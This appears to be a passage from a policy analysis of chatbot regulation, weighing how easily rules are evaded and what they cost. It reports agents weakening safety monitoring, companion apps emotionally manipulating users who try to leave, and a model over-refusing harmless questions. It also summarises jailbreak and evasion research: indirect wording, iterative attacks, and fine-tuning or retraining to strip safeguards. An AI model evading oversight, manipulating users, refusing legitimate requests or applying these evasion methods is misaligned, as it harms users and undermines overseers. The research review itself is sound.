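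Output rules are easier to evade when harmful content is hard to recognize. Social media users have long written "unalive" instead of "kill" to get past moderators. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how much wording matters to an AI model, using 647 harmful requests. Each was written in three versions with the same aim, from indirect to blunt. Given eight chances to respond to each version, Google's Gemma 4 model answered 12 of the requests at least once when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect.

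The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. For 86 percent of these requests, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful. A regulator reading such a conversation would face a similar problem, because the company could argue that an innocent-sounding question had received an innocent answer.

Violations that would be obvious to anyone who saw them can go unnoticed because there is too much content to check. Users filed more than 224 million reports on X in the first half of 2024, over a million a day, according to the company's transparency report. No regulator could review them individually. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, instead gets summaries from X. According to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), X has submitted its first quarterly report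 on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content. Ofcom is therefore supervising a rule about content partly by checking how X handles user reports, and it depends on X for the information.

Private chatbot conversations are even harder to police. Strangers can report a public post, but usually only the user and the company can see a chat, and a user who got the answer they wanted has no reason to complain.

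### Age checks and VPNs

The best evidence on evasion by users comes from US laws that require pornography sites to check ages. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) studied Google searches in states that adopted these laws, using searches in other states to estimate what would have happened without them. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and method in advance.

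Pornhub withdrew from most of these states and checked ages in the rest. Its main competitor, XVideos, ignored the laws. The table shows how searches had changed after three months, relative to the estimate.

| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |

A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another state or country. The rise in VPN searches is the least certain of the three results. Lang and colleagues reran their analysis in hundreds of ways for each search term, and about a fifth of the versions showed no such rise.

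The laws still seem to have had some effect. In their 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues note that Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. The rise for XVideos therefore offset only about a third of the fall for Pornhub, and combined searches fell by roughly a quarter. But the two sites make up only about 40 percent of the market. An adult who switches sites to avoid showing an ID also doesn't expose any child to pornography, and Google's data doesn't separate adults from children, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the children the laws were meant to protect.

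In Britain, pornography sites have had to check users' ages since July 25, 2025. Ofcom estimated that the number of daily VPN app users roughly doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to around a million by the autumn. The analytics firm Similarweb found that British visits to Pornhub fell by 47 percent in the first two weeks. That figure probably overstates the effect, because British visitors using a VPN appear to be in another country.

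Few adult websites try to stop visitors from using VPNs to avoid age checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites in Europe with two commercial VPN services. Only one site appeared to detect and block the VPNs, and two others checked ages wherever the visitor seemed to be.

People have also used VPNs to evade restrictions on AI. After Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in 2023, the share of Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52.2 percentage points on the first working day, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The increase faded over the next three days, which suggests that people had quickly found a way back in. A teenager in California could use a VPN to avoid a session limit if the chatbot company applied the limit only to visitors who seemed to be in the state. The company could make this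 harder by attaching the limit to the teenager's account.

### Providers out of reach

XVideos could ignore the state laws partly because it operates from the Czech Republic. American courts had found that it does business in the United States, but Lang and colleagues thought states would have more trouble collecting fines from a foreign company.

Ofcom's enforcement record is mixed. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information, and the site introduced checks. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Pornhub's owner was meeting its duty to keep children from seeing pornography. But the American message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a US court in 2025 and refused to pay a £20,000 fine.

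Rules are easier to enforce against large AI companies because these companies want customers and business partners in every major market. The maker of a small companion app based abroad may lose little by ignoring the rules. A government can still order app stores and hosting services to drop the app, as Congress did with TikTok, but that doesn't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

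### How well AI safeguards hold

Users can also attack the safeguards inside an AI system. The weakest is usually refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested two small open-weight models on 300 kinds of harmful behavior. With no added protection, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the behavior 34 percent of the time when given one prompt from a standard list. When a second AI model could revise its own prompt up to ten times, the figure rose to 74.3 percent.

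Anyone who can retrain a model can easily remove its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples are enough and that the process takes minutes.

Additional checks help, though results vary widely. Bayoumi and colleagues added protective instructions around each prompt and had each model review its own answer before releasing it. The attacker still succeeded on 45 percent of the behaviors with ten attempts, and both models refused harmless requests more often.

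Separate filters often miss requests that the model also fails to refuse. Gemma answered 344 requests only when they were worded more softly. Of these, the best of the four text filters in Karne's study missed 153 and the worst missed 321. Combining filters hardly helped unless Karne accepted more false alarms. But retraining one filter on all three wordings raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24 to 89 percent. These misses matter even when nobody is attacking the system, because a teenager in despair may only hint at suicide.

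Anthropic has reported much stronger results from filters that cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes roughly 198,000 attempts to get past the filters over about 1,736 hours of testing. Testers found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The filters flagged only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. But Anthropic was testing its own system, and experts from outside the testing program had beaten an earlier version with considerable effort and automated tools. The narrow subject probably helps too, since instructions for a nerve agent are easier to describe than "excessive praise".

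A developer can also remove dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. Researchers test how well this lasts by retraining the model on the missing subject until its ability returns. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine, and also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of what they had removed. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much medical text to recover as it did after removal alone. That was still only about 2 million tokens (word fragments), roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train the model.

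The financial cost is also low. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein data that excluded viral proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Before any attack, their largest model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. But in Glarou and Jaggi's test, removing tokens instead of documents only about doubled the retraining an attacker needed.

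In an earlier study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that an attacker with suitable data and the skill to use it could now undo this protection for less than $100. The models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them.

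Removing training data seems to work only for certain harms. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that it can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole technical field, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A law that made developers delete text about suicide might therefore keep a model from learning suicide methods, but it probably wouldn't stop the model from agreeing with a user who says life is not worth living.

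AI agents can weaken safeguards even when there is no attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### Open-weight models

Rules about a hosted service depend on a company running the model for users. Users can run an open-weight model themselves, without the company's filters, age checks, session limits or logs.

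The developer of an open-weight model also can't withdraw it after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. After outside testing found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a corrected version helps only if the people using the old one choose to switch.

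This leaves a large gap in Minnesota's nudification law, which puts its duties on whoever controls a service. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and a person can run such a model at home without using a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

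Some design rules still bind the developer of an open-weight model because they apply before release. A legislature can require developers to remove dangerous training data, test whether retraining brings a harmful ability back, offer limited access before publishing the weights, and disclose facts about the model. After release, ordinary service rules apply to any company that builds a product on the weights, so a companion app running on Qwen would still have to follow SB 243. Output rules can also apply to users. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to someone who publishes a fake nude, whatever software made it.

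*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models misses the real problem, because customers who can retrain a closed model can also remove its safeguards. In one experiment, ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to remove them through OpenAI's own service. But a company that offers retraining on its own servers can inspect the data and close the account, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

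### Ranking the rules by cost of evasion

No study compares all these rules, so the ranking below is a judgment. It runs from the cheapest to the most expensive to evade.

| Rule | Easiest way around it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Dismiss it | Nothing |
| Age check based on location | Use a VPN or a site that ignores the law | A few minutes, often no money |
| Memory default or session limit | Switch chatbots or open another account | A few minutes |
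| Ban on encouraging self-harm | Ask indirectly | A few attempts for the user; a possible lawsuit for the company |
| Nudification ban | Find a foreign service or run an open-weight model | Some searching or technical skill |
| Removal of dangerous data from an open-weight model | Retrain it | Under $100 in published tests, plus the right data and skills |
| Vetted access to weapons-related answers on a hosted model | Defeat the filters | Many hours of expert work |
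| Logs and factual reports | Falsify them | Legal liability, and the risk that an employee speaks up |
| License before training or release | Train in secret or move abroad | Possibly the loss of a major market |

The rules at the top of the ranking are easy to evade because each user can do it alone, with little risk. A large company would have to lie to a regulator or leave the country to evade the rules at the bottom, and many of its employees would know. Data removal and vetted access fall in between because evading them takes skills that most users lack. The ranking holds only if the user needs the regulated company. Someone who can already run a capable open-weight model at home can get around the age check, the session limit, the nudification ban and the vetting with a single download.

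## How well each approach works and what it costs

A rule that is lawful and hard to evade may still not be worth having. A reasonable measure of a rule's effectiveness is how much harm it prevents relative to the lawful use it blocks. Shutting down every chatbot would prevent all the harm chatbots cause, but it would score badly on this measure because it would also end all their lawful use.

Few studies measure both the harm a restriction prevents and the useful conversations it blocks. Engineers who test filters count how many harmful prompts a filter catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, but they rarely learn what happened to the people who typed them. Psychologists measure loneliness or attachment in trials, but they seldom count the useful conversations a restriction would prevent. The worst harms are also too rare for a trial to detect. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by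 suicide each year, so a four-week study of 2,000 people would have to be repeated nearly 50 times to expect one death.

### When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose a company's chatbot has 100 million conversations and encourages self-harm in 1 of every 10,000. To comply with an output rule, the company installs a detector that catches 95 percent of the harmful conversations and flags 0.5 percent of the others. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful conversations but also flags about 500,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 percent of its flags are right, because harmless conversations are so much more common.

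Whether that is tolerable depends on what the company does with a flag. If the chatbot only displays a crisis line, half a million people see a message they didn't need, but if it ends the conversation, they lose their answer. Employees could check the flags first. At two minutes each, that would take about 17,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for eight or nine people. A large company could easily afford this, but its employees would read half a million private conversations that broke no rule.

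A self-harm detector is most likely to misjudge people with lawful reasons to discuss the subject, such as a nurse, a novelist or a teenager worried about a friend. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 model refused 38 percent of them outright, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused far fewer, so developers have some control over how often their models refuse harmless questions.

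Now suppose the legislature instead chooses a design rule that makes every conversation pause once until the user taps a button. The following figures are invented to allow a comparison. Assume the pause takes two seconds and prevents a fifth of the harmful conversations, while the detector ends each conversation it flags, so that a wrongly flagged user loses ten minutes.

| | Detector | Pause |
|---|---|---|
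| Harmful conversations prevented | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Harmless conversations affected | About 500,000 | Nearly 100 million |
| Time lost in each | 10 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Total time lost | About 83,000 hours | About 56,000 hours |
| Harmful conversations prevented per 1,000 hours lost | 114 | 36 |

The detector prevents about three times as many harmful conversations per 1,000 hours as the pause. That would still be true if the harm were rarer, because both rules would then prevent less of it while imposing almost the same burden. But if the detector caught only 24 percent of harmful conversations, as one filter did with the requests a model answered in Karne's tests, it would prevent about 29 per 1,000 hours, fewer than the pause. The two rules would do equally well if the detector caught 30 percent.

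Adding up hours is a crude way to compare burdens. Someone could reasonably argue that losing two seconds leaves nobody worse off, however many people lose them, so the pause is almost no burden.

A catch rate of 95 percent may be too optimistic for some kinds of content. According to internal TikTok documents quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, its moderation missed a third of the material it classed as sexual solicitation of minors and half of the material glorifying sexual assault of minors (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*). The samples may have been small, since the 39.13 percent miss rate for physical abuse of minors is what 9 missed items out of 23 would give.

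The false-alarm rate can be much lower than 0.5 percent when the subject is narrow. Anthropic's filters for weapons of mass destruction flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about 50,000 conversations, and 16 percent of its flags would be correct.

### Do default settings change behavior?

The best-known evidence for default settings comes from areas such as pensions and organ donation. According to Columbia Business School's summary, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for such an inexpensive measure. When people had two options, the preselected one had an average advantage of 27 percent.

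In an experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 79 percent of participants chose to be organ donors when there was no default. That rose only to 82 percent when donating was the default, but fell to 42 percent when not donating was the default. A rule that switches off a chatbot's memory by default resembles the not-donating default, because it works against what many users would choose. But nobody in the experiment urged participants to switch, as a chatbot company might. *The Limits of Defaults* also notes that later studies have found smaller and less consistent effects.

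Some of the published effect may come from publication bias, where researchers publish successful experiments but not failures. A 2022 meta-analysis pooled 447 results on nudges, which are changes in how people encounter a choice, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected the same data for missing studies and found an effect of 0.04 (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, 2022). Their results differ by type of nudge, and each type has a rough equivalent among chatbot rules.

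| Type of nudge | Chatbot equivalent | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the structure of the choice | Memory off by default | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Giving information | A notice that the chatbot is not human | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Helping people follow through | A break reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive for changes of structure, the category that includes defaults, because the plausible range after correction ran from 0 to 0.43. For information and assistance, the evidence pointed to no average effect. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the dispute to climate policy.

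The averages may hide large differences between nudges. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that the original meta-analysis had averaged very different interventions into one number. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the near-zero average depends on a correction that assumes true effects are symmetrical, and so infers many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. The data would look much the same if most nudges did little and a few did a great deal. Using a method without that assumption, Replication Index puts the average at 0.37 among results in the expected direction.

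That figure is less useful to a legislator than it looks, because nobody knows in advance which nudges will change behavior in the expected direction. Both sides agree that effects vary widely, so it makes sense to test the particular setting a law would require.

TikTok ran such a test in 2023, when it set a default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers. They could enter a passcode to keep watching after the hour was up. They could also opt out of the limit, and the app would then prompt them to choose their own, according to Fortune (2023). The internal documents in the Kentucky case showed that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." A TikTok spokesman said the complaint cherry-picked quotes and took documents out of context.

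A drop of only a minute and a half shows that a limit teenagers can dismiss doesn't work, but that result may not apply to the one-hour session cap in Adam's Law, which only a parent can lift. No published trial appears to have tested a chatbot cap of that kind.

### Which features make people attached to chatbots?

Randomized trials have begun to separate the effects of warmth, memory and time. The most useful for a legislator is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), because it measured a feature's benefits to users as well as its harm. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions of a chatbot. The coldest was formal and distant, and the warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one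 version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised that sadness by 6 points on a 100-point scale and raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. For every 23 people given a warm version, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependence.

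Participants found the warm versions 7 points more engaging but no more helpful. The advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. So if a rule made chatbots less warm, users would probably lose some enjoyment but little practical value. The rule's benefit is also uncertain, because the warm versions had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression or anxiety, and being attached to a chatbot isn't obviously harmful in itself.

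Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants chatbots that could draw on earlier conversations. Participants noticed, but memory made little difference to how attached they became or how they felt. For legislators, a memory default is one of the easier design rules to defend in court and a limit on warmth or flattery is one of the hardest, but warmth appeared to matter more in this trial.

The evidence for limiting time is mostly correlational. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or by voice. People who used it longer ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers did not control how long anyone used it, and lonely people may use it more. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes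 a day, so the three-hour reminder in California's SB 243 would almost never have appeared.

Taking AI away altogether gives a clearer test. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after the block ended. General well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

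Working hours did not change, which suggests that the block did little harm. But participants may have got less done in the same hours, and the trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who rely on it most. The trial also provides little support for time limits, because heavy daily users did not benefit more than light ones, although people who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

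Trials of AI companionship itself disagree, partly because they differ in length. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and that the relief recurred after each use over a week. Longer trials have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or play word games for three weeks. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming.

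UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted another student became less lonely, but a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence daily journal. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that chatbot conversations might leave people lonelier.

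Together, the trials suggest that companions give brief comfort and that short daily use does most adults neither much good nor much harm. This is weak support for banning companions, but none of the trials focused on children, whom most chatbot laws are meant to protect. Averages are also a poor guide to how companions affect the few users in crisis. Stanford HAI reports that intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with few friends, though that finding is a correlation too.

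Emotional manipulation of users who try to leave a conversation looks like a better, narrower target. The same review describes an audit in which five of six companion apps did this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested messages such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" on 1,161 people, and according to the review, these tactics significantly increased engagement. A ban on manipulative farewells would be an output rule. A legislature could get much the same benefit by requiring an exit button that closes the conversation without a reply, and users would probably lose nothing they wanted.

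### Do reminders that a chatbot isn't human help?

New York requires AI companions to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and again every three hours, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). SB 243 requires a similar three-hour reminder for minors. The theory is that users will become less attached if they remember that they are not talking to a person.

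Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, dispute this in an opinion paper summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Users of companion chatbots generally know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could lead them to reveal more. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone. The researchers worry most that a suicidal user might want to leave the human world to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died expressed in their last message.

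Their argument is plausible but indirect, since they did not run an experiment on reminders. Some evidence points the other way. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people revealed more, and felt better supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. This suggests that a notice may reduce disclosure among people who mistake a chatbot for a person, but it doesn't show how a reminder affects people who already know they are talking to AI.

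*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which concerned politics. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including its aim and the order to conceal it.

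| Notice | Shift toward the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone knew they were talking to AI with or without the label, so it gave them no new information, but disclosing the AI's instructions did. A similar notice for companion chatbots might say that the company designed the chatbot to keep users talking, if that is true. This notice would also be easier to defend in court than a warning about mental health. Nobody knows whether it would weaken an emotional attachment the way disclosing the instructions weakened a political argument.

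### What the rules cost

The cost of a rule depends less on whether it concerns design or output than on what it requires.

| Rule | What lawful users lose | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A few seconds | A timer |
| Memory off by default | Continuity between conversations, until someone turns it on | A setting |
| One-hour session cap | The rest of a long conversation | A timer and user accounts |
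| Age check | Anonymity, and access for adults who can't or won't prove their age | A verification service and secure storage |
| Ban on encouraging self-harm | Answers that filters wrongly block | Filters, testing, reviewers and money for lawsuits |

Both kinds of rule can reduce users' privacy. To enforce an output rule, software or employees must examine what people say, while an age check or a cap linked to an account requires the company to know who they are. A memory default can improve privacy if the company also stores less. Even a simple reminder may put privacy at risk. WUWM (2026) reports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern that people who confide more after a reminder don't have the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

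Small companies bear a heavier burden because much of the expense is fixed. If an audit and an age-check system cost $200,000, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of its revenue on them, and one with $1 million spends 20 percent. After Europe's general privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to a 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues. Many of the lost apps had few users, and some may have handled data badly. Output rules can be just as hard on a small company, since one lawsuit over a chatbot's reply could bankrupt it.

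Exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does, reduces this cost but can miss risky products. A ten-person company's companion app may have more lonely teenage users than a large company's coding assistant.

Design rules also go out of date faster than output rules. Until 2022, American safety standards required headlights to have separate high and low beams. This kept adaptive headlights, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver, off American roads for years after Europeans could buy them. A cap on chatbot sessions could become outdated in the same way, because it is designed for a person who sits down, talks and stops, while an AI agent may work all night and message its user in the morning. Computing thresholds go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. A ban on encouraging self-harm would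 apply to all of these AI products without amendment, although companies would have to keep retraining their filters.

### What courts do with the evidence

When a law burdens speech, this evidence can determine whether a court finds it narrowly tailored. In *Turner*, the cable television case, the Supreme Court said a rule must relieve the harm "in a direct and material way". It sent the case back in 1994 because the record did not contain enough evidence, and upheld the law in 1997 after 18 months of further fact-finding.

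Strict scrutiny requires stronger evidence. In *Brown*, the Court dismissed research on violent video games because most of it showed only correlation and the effects were small. A company would raise the same objections to the link Fang and colleagues found between heavy chatbot use and dependence. Kirk and colleagues assigned people to each version at random, so their findings on warmth are harder to dismiss, but a challenger could still point out that nobody's mental health got worse.

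Both sides could use TikTok's figure in a dispute over California's one-hour cap. The state would argue that a limit children can dismiss has failed, so nothing less restrictive than parental control will work. The company would reply that a 60-minute limit saved a minute and a half, so California has no proof that a stricter one would improve anyone's health. The state has the better argument on whether a less restrictive measure would work, but the company has the better one on whether the cap itself does.

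Courts don't always require experimental evidence that a rule works. The Ninth Circuit upheld California's private-account default largely because its logic seemed sound. This leniency helps states most with content-neutral rules. A state defending a default setting for AI memory might still have to explain why memory made little difference in the best trial so far.

Companies have the data to settle many of these questions, because they constantly test new features on some users and compare those users with the rest. The public learned of TikTok's result only because Kentucky's lawyers failed to redact a court filing properly. A legislature could require large chatbot companies to try a proposed setting on a random sample of accounts and report what happened to use, complaints and crisis referrals. Those reports would show whether the setting worked before the state imposed it on everyone.
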